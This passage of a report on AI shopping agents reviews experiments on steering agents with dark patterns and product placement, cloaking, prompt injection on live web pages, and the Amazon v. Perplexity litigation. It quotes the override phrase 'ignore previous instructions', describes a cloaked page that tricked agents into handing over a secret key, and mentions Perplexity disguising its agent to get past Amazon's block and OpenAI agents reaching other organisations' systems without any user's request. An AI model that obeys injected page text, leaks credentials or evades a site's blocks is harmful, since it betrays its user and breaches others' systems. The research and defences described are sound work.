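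Meunier and Major write that a site can learn nothing about a visitor from a missing signature, and that their draft gives sites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently. The draft can't stop sites from doing so, however. If a site lets unsigned visitors read at about human speed and asks for a signature only for heavier use, Consumer Reports can still check prices and a researcher can still collect a modest sample. If it demands a signature for every automated visit, operators that want to stay anonymous have to disguise their bots again.

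Strict lists would also limit which agents people can use. Someone who runs an open-source agent on their own computer can inspect its instructions and keep a full record of what it did, which a company's cloud service may not allow. But no company signs that agent's requests. Its owner can publish a key on a personal domain, but this makes them recognisable on every site the agent visits, and the agent will probably still not be on the default list. An airline that admits only listed agents would therefore turn away some of the agents that users can supervise most closely.

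## Web pages that steer or deceive agents

A site that admits an agent still controls what the agent reads. A shop can word, arrange or alter its pages so that agents buy what it most wants to sell. Some ways of doing this are ordinary salesmanship and others are attacks. A kettle shop could use all four of the main methods harmlessly:

| Method | What it is | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned product text | Wording a description to appeal to AI buyers | The shop adds a kettle's true boiling time, having noticed that agents prefer kettles that list one |
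| Dark pattern | A page design that pushes visitors into choices they did not intend | The order form opens with a tick in the box for free gift wrapping |
| Cloaking | Serving one version of a page to some visitors and a different version to others | Agents get the kettle page without its animated banner |
| Prompt injection | Text placed in content that an AI system reads so that it follows the text's author instead of its user | A hidden line tells AI visitors to end their answer with a rhyme about tea |

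### Position, labels and product text

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop to find out what sways an AI buyer. Each page displayed eight products in two rows of four. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a screenshot of the page and told them to pick a good product for a typical person. For each of eight product types, such as staplers and toothpaste, they generated 500 pages with random positions, labels, prices, ratings and review counts. Because they assigned the labels at random, product quality could not explain a label's effect.

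They analysed the choices with a conditional logit model. Each product j has a score U_j, which adds up the effects of its position, labels, price and reviews. The probability that the agent buys it is

P(j) = exp(U_j) / (exp(U_1) + … + exp(U_8))

For Claude Sonnet 4, the label "Overall Pick" added 1.06 to a product's score, which multiplies the odds that the model chooses it by exp(1.06), or about 2.9. The label would raise a 10% chance of being chosen to about 24%.

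| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Average rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

All three models favoured the top row, but they preferred different columns. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row as in the bottom right corner. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and position still mattered when they received a plain list instead of a screenshot. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a model update can change what an agent buys from the same shop without the user being told why.

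These preferences can cost users money. Allouah and colleagues estimate that a product with the "Overall Pick" label could cost 138% more and still sell as often to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The user in this experiment had stated no preferences, so trusting a recommendation was not necessarily a mistake. But GPT-4.1 did make a mistake in about 9% of trials where the price difference was small, by choosing the more expensive of two otherwise identical products.

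Sellers can also gain from wording alone, without giving the user a better product. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model was buying. Most rewrites had no significant effect, but one phone cover gained 23.6 points when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the buyer.

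### Dark patterns in experiments on 2025 models

Dark patterns are common on live websites, where designers aim them at people. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 review by consumer protection agencies that found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the sites and apps it examined. For this paper, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues built TrickyArena to see how agents respond to dark patterns. It has four websites with 14 patterns that the researchers could switch on and off, including one that added a warranty to the shopping cart without asking. Six agents running on GPT-4o attempted 88 pairings of a task with a single pattern, three times each.

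The agents fell for the pattern an average of 41% of the time, ranging from 12% for Agent-E to 72% for Skyvern. The agents that completed the most tasks were also the most susceptible. Weaker agents often got stuck before reaching the checkout where the warranty would have cost their users money, so their low rates do not mean they were safer.

Dark patterns could also be more effective in combination. The agent Browser Use ignored an advertisement for political donations when it was the only dark pattern on a news site. When three pop-ups also appeared, the agent opened several at once, clicked on elements behind them and pressed "donate now".

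*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on 600 generated tasks and 100 stored copies of real web pages. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) used software in the visitor's browser to add dark patterns to 55 live websites, and compared five agents with 29 people. The added patterns were realistic enough that 25 of the 29 people believed they came from the websites themselves.

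| Experiment | Tasks | Agents fell for the pattern | People fell for the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ersoy and colleagues | 88 combinations on four test sites | 12–72% | Not tested |
| Cuvin and colleagues | 600 generated tasks | 60–79% | 31% |
| Guo and colleagues | 313 tasks on live sites | 32–38% | 33% |

People did about equally well in both comparisons, but the agents did far worse in DECEPTICON. Differences in how the researchers designed the patterns may explain the gap. Claims that a product was popular fooled agents in 60–94% of the DECEPTICON tasks that used them, but in about 7% of those in SusBench. Guo and colleagues' participants were also young, well-educated and frequent online shoppers, so the public might do worse.

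In SusBench, people and agents had trouble with the same designs. Together they avoided 99% of the traps that relied on a more prominent button, but only 29% of those that used preselected options and 11% of those that hid information, such as a fee that appears only after a click. An agent as careful as its user would therefore still miss the patterns most likely to cost money.

The way an agent reads a page also affects which dark patterns it falls for. Ersoy and colleagues compared three agents with and without vision. With vision, all three completed fewer tasks and two fell for more dark patterns. SusBench helps explain why vision can help or hurt. Agents that saw only screenshots avoided 66% of pop-up advertisements, compared with 93–100% for agents that also read the page's code and could find a barely visible close button. But the screenshot agents did better with advertisements disguised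 as ordinary buttons, where the other agents' software sometimes marked out the button but not the word "Advertisement" above it.

### Newer models still buy what the shop puts first

Cuvin and colleagues found that larger models and those that reasoned for longer were more susceptible to dark patterns. Results from 2026 suggest that this has reversed, although the newer test concerns steering without false statements. In *CAVEAT* (2026), Li, Epperson and colleagues built nine simulated marketplaces and gave agents 52 shopping tasks, each with about 70 products. In each task, exactly one product met all the user's requirements and was best on every stated preference. The agents attempted each task three times in a neutral version of the marketplace and three times in one that promoted other products. Both versions had the same prices and product facts, all of which an agent could find before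 paying.

Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of neutral trials and 17.3% of steered ones. The strongest, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on its low reasoning setting, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. On the 20 tasks set in a general store, Li and colleagues also tested each steering method separately with this model:

| Steering method | Trials in which the agent bought the best product |
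|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Sponsored products near the top | 63% |
| Ranking that favours certain products | 75% |
| Full price shown only on the product page | 83% |
| Preselected extras or upgrades | 90% |
| Discount labels and highlighted features | 93% |
| Extra steps to reach other products | 95% |
| Prominent ratings and badges | 97% |
| Low-stock and popularity notices | 98% |
| All eight together | 52% |

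Sponsored products did the most damage here, but in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, the word "Sponsored" made agents slightly less likely to buy. These results are compatible because they varied the label separately from the product's position, and a paid place near the top can bring a seller far more purchases than the label loses.

With all eight methods active in the general store, GPT-5.6-Sol bought the best product more often with more reasoning, in 52% of trials on its low setting and 90% on its high setting. But when Li and colleagues increased the catalogue to 2,112 products, the agent on its high setting bought the best product in 90% of trials in the neutral shop and in none of the 50 steered trials. In each steered trial, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought an acceptable product from that page.

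The order of preferences in the user's own request also mattered. When a request for a laptop mentioned low weight before battery life, the agent tended to buy the lightest laptop it had looked at, and when battery life came first, it tended to buy the one with the longest battery life. Across all five product types, the agent followed the first-mentioned preference in 86 of 100 trials, although the user had not ranked the preferences.

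These figures do not measure how often agents choose badly in real shops. Li and colleagues always promoted products other than the best one, whereas a real shop sometimes promotes the product that suits the user. They also counted a near miss as a failure. But they left out fake reviews, false discounts and other deception that some real shops use.

### A page that only the agent sees

Users can detect this kind of steering because anyone who opens the shop sees the same sponsored products. Cloaking prevents this check. A site that can recognise agents can show them a different page, so a user who opens the same address to see what the agent read gets the version for people.

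Spammers have long used cloaking to show search engines a more attractive page than visitors get, and phishing sites use it to hide from security scanners. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) tested cloaking against agents on a private website with instructions for programmers. The site showed people the ordinary page but showed agents one that asked them to prove their identity with a secret key stored on the user's computer. Agents running on Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro all gave the site the key. The agents could then go on to the real instructions, so their users might have noticed nothing wrong.

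This demonstration used only one website and one coding tool, and Zychlinski gives no example of a live site that does it. He proposes large-scale scans to find out how common it is. A less dramatic version would be easier to miss. For example, an airline could show agents a higher fare or leave out its cheapest one, and they would truthfully report the lowest price they had seen.

Zychlinski suggests that agents vary their browser traits and blend in with human visitors to make cloaking harder. That conflicts with efforts to have agents identify themselves, because a signature also helps a dishonest site decide which page to serve. An operator could keep signing its requests but occasionally send unsigned ones, if the site allows them, and compare the pages. A difference would be a reason to investigate but not proof of deception, because prices change and many sites personalise their pages.

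### Hidden instructions on live websites

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its user's request and a web page's text as one stream of words, with no reliable boundary between them. A sentence on the page that looks like an instruction may therefore override the user's request.

Researchers have made many such attacks work in laboratories. *AI Agent Traps*, by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, sorts attacks on agents into six types. These target an agent's perception, reasoning, memory and actions, its dealings with other agents, and the person supervising it, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI*. Franklin says that every type has "documented proof-of-concept attacks", which show that each type can work but not how often anyone uses it.

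For evidence of use, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 typical phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". After checking the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Just 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the sample had any. Two other sources, which index devices connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387. An injection could have more than one aim:

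| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Exposing AI bots, for example by making them include a certain word | 3,096 |
| Overriding the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, person or source | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Many of these injections are therefore site owners' attempts to keep AI systems away or catch them, and the owners may not have had browsing agents in mind. The injections can still spoil a task for a user whose agent reads the page. Some injections come from people other than the site's owner. In the Common Crawl sample, 17.6% were in content such as job advertisements and marketplace listings, and 1.8% were in comments and other user posts. A shop could expose agents to an instruction that one of its sellers wrote.

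About 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that browsers do not display. Khodayari and colleagues tested the injections in 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing them. Smaller models that received a page as plain text followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time. When the models also received the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. However, summarising a page is less risky than shopping with a user's logins, and the search could find only phrases the researchers already knew to look for.

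Google also searched Common Crawl and found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and a trap that sent AI visitors to a page that never finished loading. Some website owners only asked AI systems to add useful context to their summaries. Google found few attempts at theft or destruction, and these were crude, but the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It published no totals, so the increase may amount to only a few pages. At eight pages per million, traps are still rare, though Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with them. However, neither count covers most social media, and an attacker needs only one page that many agents visit.

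### Which defences work

The simplest defence is to warn the agent. Ersoy and colleagues tried three levels of warning in two scenarios. The most detailed warning, which named the dark pattern and explained how to avoid it, cut susceptibility by about 32%, but the agents still fell for 43% of the patterns. Users could rarely give such a warning, because they would have to know about the trap in advance. Cuvin and colleagues also found that warnings and separate safety models helped inconsistently.

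Changing how the agent shops works better. Li and colleagues had agents write down the user's requirements before browsing and gave them a tool to check, before paying, whether they had searched enough and knew the full price. With GPT-5.6-Terra, a smaller version of the model, best-product purchases in the steered general store rose from 12% to 67%. Written advice to do the same raised them only to 30%. In the huge catalogue, the new procedure raised GPT-5.6-Sol's best-product purchases from zero to 80%, and most of the gain came from the checking tool. The agent took 2.6 times as long, and an operator that charges a flat fee may not want to pay for the extra time.

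Training can help smaller models follow such a procedure. Qwen3.5-27B, which users can run themselves, bought the best product in 4% of trials with the procedure alone and in 23% after training on examples from a stronger model. That success rate is still too low to trust it with a large purchase.

A second model can also check each click before the agent makes it. In *Don't Click That*, Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained such a checker and made the penalty for approving a deceptive click ten times the basic penalty for rejecting a legitimate one. They report a 53.8% reduction in susceptibility to deception. One agent, UI-TARS, fell for deceptive elements in 23.5% of tasks on its own and 1.5% with the checker, and it completed more tasks. With a smaller checker it fell for none, but its success rate dropped from 43.5% to 35.5% because the checker rejected too many legitimate clicks.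 Such a checker examines one click at a time, so it can catch a disguised button but can't detect that the agent missed a better product on a page it never opened.

None of these experiments measured how much it helps to have a user confirm a purchase. In SusBench, OpenAI's agent often asked for permission, but Guo and colleagues had another model answer for the user, and its answer was always yes. A real user might have caught some of the mistakes. However, several participants said they dismissed pop-ups by reflex, and when they shopped for themselves they avoided only 44% of preselected options. Users would probably respond by reflex to a message that reads only "Buy this kettle?" A more useful message would list the final price, every paid extra and how many of the results the agent had looked at.

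A record of the pages the agent visited would let the user check the purchase afterwards. Nobody in these experiments measured whether users would read one. Ersoy and colleagues logged every click, scroll and keystroke, filmed each session, and used the recordings to work out why agents had failed. Operators could keep similar records for users, including any hidden text that the software passed to the model.

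### What the law says about deceiving an agent

Existing consumer law covers part of the problem. Guo and colleagues point to Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices that harm consumers, and to the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which applies even when harm is only a risk. The EU's Digital Services Act also regulates manipulative design online. Regulators have acted against companies whose pages led people to renew subscriptions without realising it. Guo and colleagues think these laws suit the patterns that both agents and people miss, because those patterns hide or obscure the truth.

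Legislators wrote these rules for people who read the page themselves. Under EU law, for instance, the test is generally how a practice would affect an average consumer. A shop could argue that no consumer saw the page, or that a person would have understood what the agent misread. The user could reply that the shop took a consumer's money by misleading the consumer's agent. It is unclear how courts would rule.

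Whether steering an agent counts as deception probably depends on the method. A true description that happens to appeal to AI models is hard to distinguish from good advertising. Steering with true statements is less clear-cut. Li and colleagues note that regulators restrict some forms of it, such as revealing part of a price late, because the overall impression can mislead. A false price that a shop shows only to agents looks much more like ordinary deception. An instruction that makes an agent hand over a user's data may also break laws against fraud or computer misuse.

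Cloaking would make even a strong case hard to prove. An investigator who opened the page in an ordinary browser would see the honest version, and the shop could change the version shown to agents at any time. The best evidence might be the agent's copy of the page, if its operator had kept one and was willing to give it to the user.

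## The court fight over agents in users' accounts, 2025–2026

A shop can forbid agents in its terms of use, but a customer may let one into their account anyway. Amazon took the question of whose permission counts to a US court in November 2025, when it sued Perplexity over the agent in its Comet browser. In August 2026, an appeals court sided with Perplexity. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned that the customer was accessing Amazon, using the agent as a tool. But the court did not decide whose permission counts, and Amazon can still block agents and enforce its terms against customers.

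### Earlier rulings on access to websites

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US federal law against unauthorised access to computers. Congress wrote it in the 1980s to punish hacking. It is mostly a criminal law, but a company can also sue under it if a violation has cost at least $5,000 within a year. Five earlier cases show how US courts have dealt with unwanted access:

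| Case | Dispute | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| eBay v. Bidder's Edge (2000) | A company's crawler kept copying eBay's auction listings after eBay objected | The crawler was probably trespassing on eBay's servers, so the court ordered the company to stop using it |
| Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016) | A company used Facebook accounts with their owners' consent | The company broke the CFAA by continuing after Facebook told it to stop |
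| Van Buren v. United States (2021) | A police officer searched a database for money, using access he had for his job | Misusing information that one is allowed to look up does not violate the CFAA |
| hiQ v. LinkedIn (2022) | A company copied public LinkedIn profiles | Copying pages that anyone can open probably does not violate the CFAA |
| Meta v. Bright Data (2024) | A company copied public Facebook and Instagram pages | Meta's terms did not forbid copying by visitors who were not logged in |

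The last two rulings concern public pages, but an agent that reorders printer paper has to enter a customer's account, so the closest precedent was Power Ventures. In that case, a company called Power combined people's contacts from several social networks on one page and used their Facebook accounts to send invitations to their friends. The court compared this to borrowing jewellery from a friend's safe deposit box. The friend can lend you the key, but the bank can still refuse to let you in if you arrive with a shotgun. On that reasoning, an agent needs permission from both the customer and the site.

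### Amazon sues Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity began over Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" tool. In November 2024, the tool was placing orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, according to Amazon's complaint as reported by Retail Insight Network. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Perplexity agreed to stop, but in 2025 it released Comet, whose agent can shop in a customer's own account. Amazon says it first detected the agent that August.

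Perplexity chose not to identify the agent in its user-agent string. Amazon wanted this information so that it could block the agent. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of changing Comet to get around an early block, but the companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string.

Amazon sued on November 4, 2025, under the CFAA and a similar California law, and asked for a preliminary injunction to keep the agent out while the case continued. Judge Maxine Chesney indicated it was a close call but granted the injunction on March 9, 2026. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that the customer's permission was not enough under this ruling.

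Chesney also told Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained this way, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that she refused Perplexity's request to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond, which would have covered Perplexity's losses if the order turned out to be wrong. On March 17, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused the injunction until it could hear the appeal.

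### Why the appeals court lifted the ban

The decision of August 4 depends on how Comet works:

1. The user asks the agent to find a product on Amazon.
2. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The agent takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. Those servers send back instructions, such as which button to click.
5. The browser clicks the button and requests the next page from Amazon.

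Perplexity's servers receive the page content and direct the clicks but never contact Amazon's servers. The court took its clearest description of this from a brief by the EFF, Mozilla and other groups.

The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Smith read "whoever" to mean a person or a company, so the agent could not break the law. In Van Buren, the Supreme Court had described access as entering a computer system. Smith concluded that the user entered Amazon's system, and that Perplexity did not also enter it through the agent merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

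Amazon argued that the agent acts autonomously under the direction of Perplexity's servers, so its actions are Perplexity's. Perplexity compared the agent to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address at the checkout without making Apple a visitor to the shop. The court did not fully accept either argument. It acknowledged that the agent does more than passively collect data, but said no earlier case fitted well.

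It also helped Perplexity that the CFAA is a criminal law, because courts resolve real ambiguity in such laws in favour of the accused. Smith worried too that if Perplexity was breaking into Amazon's computers, its users might be guilty of helping it. He thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to expose them to prosecution for using a browser in this way.

The court did not overrule Power Ventures. It noted that the judges in that case had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had discussed only whether it was authorised. In the new case, the court found no access by Perplexity, so it did not consider authorisation. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but stresses that it is narrow.

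Directing the clicks is hard to distinguish from entering the site. A Comet user may type one sentence, and Perplexity's servers then select dozens of steps. A hacker who took over a stranger's browser would also send instructions from elsewhere, and few people would say the stranger was accessing the site. The difference is that the Comet user asked for the task. The court did not say how far an agent can depart from the user's request before its actions count as the operator's. It also left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the agent closely enough to be the one accessing Amazon.

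### Amazon's petition and its new complaint

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the judges should have deferred to Chesney's findings of fact and applied one of the court's earlier decisions (MLex, 2026). It also warned that site owners were losing the ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents". The court rejected the petition on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

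The appeals court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the two computer-access laws, and sent the case back to Chesney's court, where it continues. On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with the facts about its own servers. Constantin (2026) writes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon now relies on contract law. New facts about Perplexity's servers could also revive the CFAA claim, since the appeals court limited its ruling to the evidence it had seen.

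### Agents that run on the operator's servers

Comet runs on the user's computer, but other agents use a browser on the operator's servers. The ruling does not cover them, and its reasoning fits some arrangements better than others:

| Arrangement | Whose computer contacts the shop? | Who would probably count as accessing it? |
|---|---|---|
| The user runs both the agent and its AI model at home | The user's | The user |
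| The agent runs in the user's browser and gets instructions from the operator, as Comet does | The user's | The user, according to the Ninth Circuit |
| The operator's cloud browser logs in to the user's account | The operator's | Unclear; Power Ventures favours the shop |
| The operator orders through an account it manages, as Amazon says Buy with Pro did | Probably the operator's | Probably the operator |

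The operator of a cloud browser could still argue that the user was in charge, even though it could not deny that its own computers connected to the shop's. Commenting on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman cites the Cablevision case, in which a company recorded television programmes on its own equipment at its customers' request. The court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button to record.

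Goldman also recalls a 2007 case that points the other way. Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software let ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. As he understands the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG relayed their requests through many IP addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. He expects courts to look closely at how operators help their users, and to treat an operator as the one acting if its help crosses a line that nobody has yet defined. Disguising an agent's traffic might therefore count against its operator.

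For now, operators have a legal reason to run agents on users' own computers, because the ruling protects those agents most clearly. Users can also more easily watch what an agent does there. But sites have the most trouble recognising these agents, and operators cannot safely give them a private key for signing requests, so they are hard to trace to a company.

### Security, advertising and competition

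In its cease-and-desist letter of October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) objected that Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. Amazon added that hiding the agent made these risks harder to manage. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that Amazon's complaint also cited reports of attacks on Comet, including one called CometJacking that used the browser's assistant to steal data.

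Perplexity replied that it had dealt with the risks and that Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce them. The appeals court considered Amazon's evidence weak. Only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon. Hidden instructions are a real danger with any agent that can use a customer's login, but Amazon did not show that Comet had harmed its customers.

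Perplexity says Amazon's real motive is advertising. In its appeal brief, it accused Amazon of wanting to "bombard" users with ads and promote its own AI tools (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). SiliconANGLE suggests tens of billions of dollars in advertising could be at stake. Amazon denies that advertising is its motive, although it has complained about having to filter agents' ad views out of advertisers' bills. It says Comet makes shopping worse, for example by not offering to add a product to an existing delivery, an option that can reduce the number of shipments.

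The experiments with simulated shops showed that agents make poor purchases. Sponsored products near the top of the results caused many of those mistakes, so an agent doesn't necessarily free its user from a shop's advertising. The court found Amazon's claim of lost goodwill too abstract. Customers who had chosen to use an agent might blame it, rather than the shop, for a bad purchase.

Amazon's position on competition is awkward. It offers its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and an experimental agent, Buy for Me, that buys from other retailers, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand*. If Amazon can exclude rival agents, its customers may have to use an assistant whose operator also sells the goods and the advertising. Smith wrote that the injunction would "impair consumer choice". Amazon replies that other intermediaries already need consent. It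 compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

A label alone would not have settled the dispute, because Amazon wants agents to identify themselves and also wants the right to refuse them.

### What websites can still do

The Ninth Circuit did not order Amazon to admit agents. On September 20, 2026, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Users who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a pop-up notice that access by an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had accepted. Amazon also planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

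According to Constantin, Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse keeps these details in secure storage and can use them without seeing them. Amazon managed to block Muse without a label identifying it as an agent, so a large company can enforce a ban technically even when it cannot rely on the CFAA. A small shop may not be able to. Customers at least learn from the pop-up that Amazon turned their agent away, which they would not learn from a silent block.

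A site can also use its contract with the customer to restrict agents. In a footnote, the appeals court said its decision does not prevent Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. A shop could suspend a customer's account for using an agent or sue the customer, though suing would cost far more than a small order is worth. LinkedIn eventually won against hiQ on a contract claim, although hiQ had earlier succeeded under the CFAA.

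Claims against operators also remain possible, because the court expressly left tort law open. A shop might accuse an operator of inducing customers to break their contracts. It could also allege trespass, as eBay did, but California's highest court has since required proof that the visitor damaged or impaired the computer, or threatened to, which one agent buying one item would be unlikely to do.

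Goldman sees problems with either outcome and expects no easy answer. If courts enforce every ban in a site's terms, people could face legal trouble for ordinary browsing because they hadn't checked whether each site allowed their software. If courts ignore such bans, site owners lose a power they need against hostile visitors.

### How the ruling could shift liability to users

The ruling makes it easier for users to choose their own agents, including ones that compete with a site's own assistant. This helps accountability because users can leave an agent that serves its operator or the shop rather than them. But under the same reasoning, the user is the one who enters the site. Masnick (2026) points out in *Ninth Circuit* that if courts look for a person behind the agent, that person may be the user.

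The criminal risk to users currently looks small. The court didn't think Congress meant to punish Comet's users, and it had said in Power Ventures that breaking a site's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA. A direct warning could change this. Power became liable because it continued after Facebook's letter, and Amazon might argue that its pop-up similarly withdraws a customer's permission to use an agent. No court has accepted that argument against a customer.

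Users are more likely to face a dispute over a mistake. Suppose a customer asks for four packs of printer paper and the agent orders forty. The shop sees an order placed from the customer's account and browser. Perplexity told the court that its agent has no intent beyond what the user directs. It could make a similar argument to the customer, even though the customer asked for only four packs. The ruling does not settle who pays for such a mistake, and the customer would need a record of the agent's steps to show what went wrong.

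The operator can also be liable for what it does with the user's data. On November 27, 2026, two users of Perplexity's Comet browser filed a proposed class action against the company. They allege that Comet sent Perplexity the full address of every page they visited, including any search terms in it, even after they turned off access to their history. Bot Mutiny's *Perplexity Comet Browser Class Action Over Browsing URLs* (2026) notes that no court has tested these claims. A court could find that the users made the visits themselves and still hold Perplexity responsible for secretly collecting the addresses.

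California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over tests in which its agents reached other organisations' systems. The state relies on its Unfair Competition Law and seeks $2,500 for each violation, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). OpenAI can't argue that its agents were acting for customers, because no customer had requested the tests. The Perplexity ruling therefore gives it little help, since that ruling depended on users who had chosen to visit the site.

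### How Europe and Britain treat the same question

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers anyone who makes a computer perform a function in order to gain access they know to be unauthorised, even if they never enter a computer themselves. An operator that sends instructions to an agent might therefore find it harder to avoid liability under the Act than under the CFAA. Consent has to come from someone entitled to control access to the data, and the Act does not say whether a shop's customer has that right over their own account.

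In a 2015 case about Ryanair's flight data, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a site can limit copying by contract even if neither copyright nor the special EU database right protects the data.

For payment accounts, though, EU law gives the customer's permission priority. Since 2018, customers have been able to let a regulated company read their account data or start a payment, even if the company has no contract with the bank. The company must identify itself to the bank, which can refuse access only for documented reasons related to fraud or unauthorised use. If the company is responsible for an unauthorised payment, the bank refunds the customer first and then recovers the money from the company. Britain has kept similar rules. Shops have no such duty to admit customers' agents, and customers have no equivalent right to a refund if their agent makes a bad purchase.

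## Sites and checkouts rebuilt for agents

Shopify, which supplies the software behind many online shops, accepted agents while Amazon was turning them away. In September 2026, Shopify opened the checkouts of all its eligible merchants to browsing agents, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Opens Store Checkouts to AI Agents* (2026). Other companies publish plain-text copies of their pages, label their buttons for software, or let agents order without clicking through the page.

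### Why travel firms and shops invite agents sooner than publishers

An airline earns its fare whether a person or an agent books the ticket, whereas an ad-funded newspaper needs people to look at its pages. Akamai says the travel industry has reacted positively to agents, though it gives no figures. Routine business trips suit agents because someone who visits the same office every month tends to want the same flight and hotel.

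Akamai says retailers have more to lose because an agent sent for one item may skip the shop's recommendations. Shops that sell limited-edition trainers or concert tickets also worry that agents can now do what resellers' custom-built bots do.

Publishers are more guarded, judging by two surveys in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*. In one, 56.4% of news publishers used robots.txt to block at least one AI crawler, compared with 10.3% of the open web. In the other, 3.2% of publishers had an llms.txt file, which is meant to help AI systems navigate a site, compared with 7.9% of the open web.

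### Plain-text pages and llms.txt

Much of a web page's code controls menus and layout, and reading it makes an agent slower and more expensive to run. Some sites therefore offer a copy in Markdown, a plain-text format that marks headings and links with a few symbols. An agent can request the copy with an HTTP header or fetch it from a separate address. For example, adding `.md` to the address of OpenAI's *Checkout API reference* opens the Markdown version.

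In April 2026, Cloudflare's *Introducing the Agent Readiness score* reported a scan of the 200,000 most visited domains, leaving out ad servers and other sites that agents have no reason to visit. Only 3.9% supplied Markdown on request, according to webhosting.today (2026).

An llms.txt file is a short guide to a site, also in Markdown. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research company Answer.AI, proposed it in September 2024. A shoe shop might post this:

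```
# Example Shoes
> Running shoes, sold online in the US.

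## Help
- [Sizes](/sizes.md): how our sizes compare with other brands
- [Returns](/returns.md): free returns within 30 days
```

Despite its name, the file does not work like robots.txt, because it neither permits nor forbids anything. Estimates of how many sites have one depend heavily on the sample:

| Sample | Date | Share with llms.txt |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million websites tracked by Originality.ai | May 2026 | 1.2% |
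| DataDome's sample of the open web | July 2026 | 7.9% |
| Random sample of sites that Common Crawl could fetch | July 2026 | 11.7% |
| 137,210 domains that use Ahrefs' analytics | May 2026 | 28% |

Ahrefs sells tools for search optimisation, so its customers are more likely than most to try such a file. Originality.ai's count rose from 4,088 files in June 2025 to 36,120 in May 2026, according to PPC Land.

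*We Analyzed 137K Sites* (Linehan, 2026) found that 97% of the roughly 38,000 such files on domains in the Ahrefs sample received no requests in May 2026. The rest received about 22,000 requests in total, 19.5% of them from AI bots. Agents disguised as ordinary browsers would probably have been counted as people, but that category made up only 4% of requests.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, fetched llms.txt files more often than any AI search or assistant bot. This fits the view of Google's John Mueller, who called llms.txt a "temporary crutch" for coding tools that read technical documentation. In May 2026, Google told site owners in its search guide that they didn't need the file, but days later its Chrome team added a check for it to a website testing tool.

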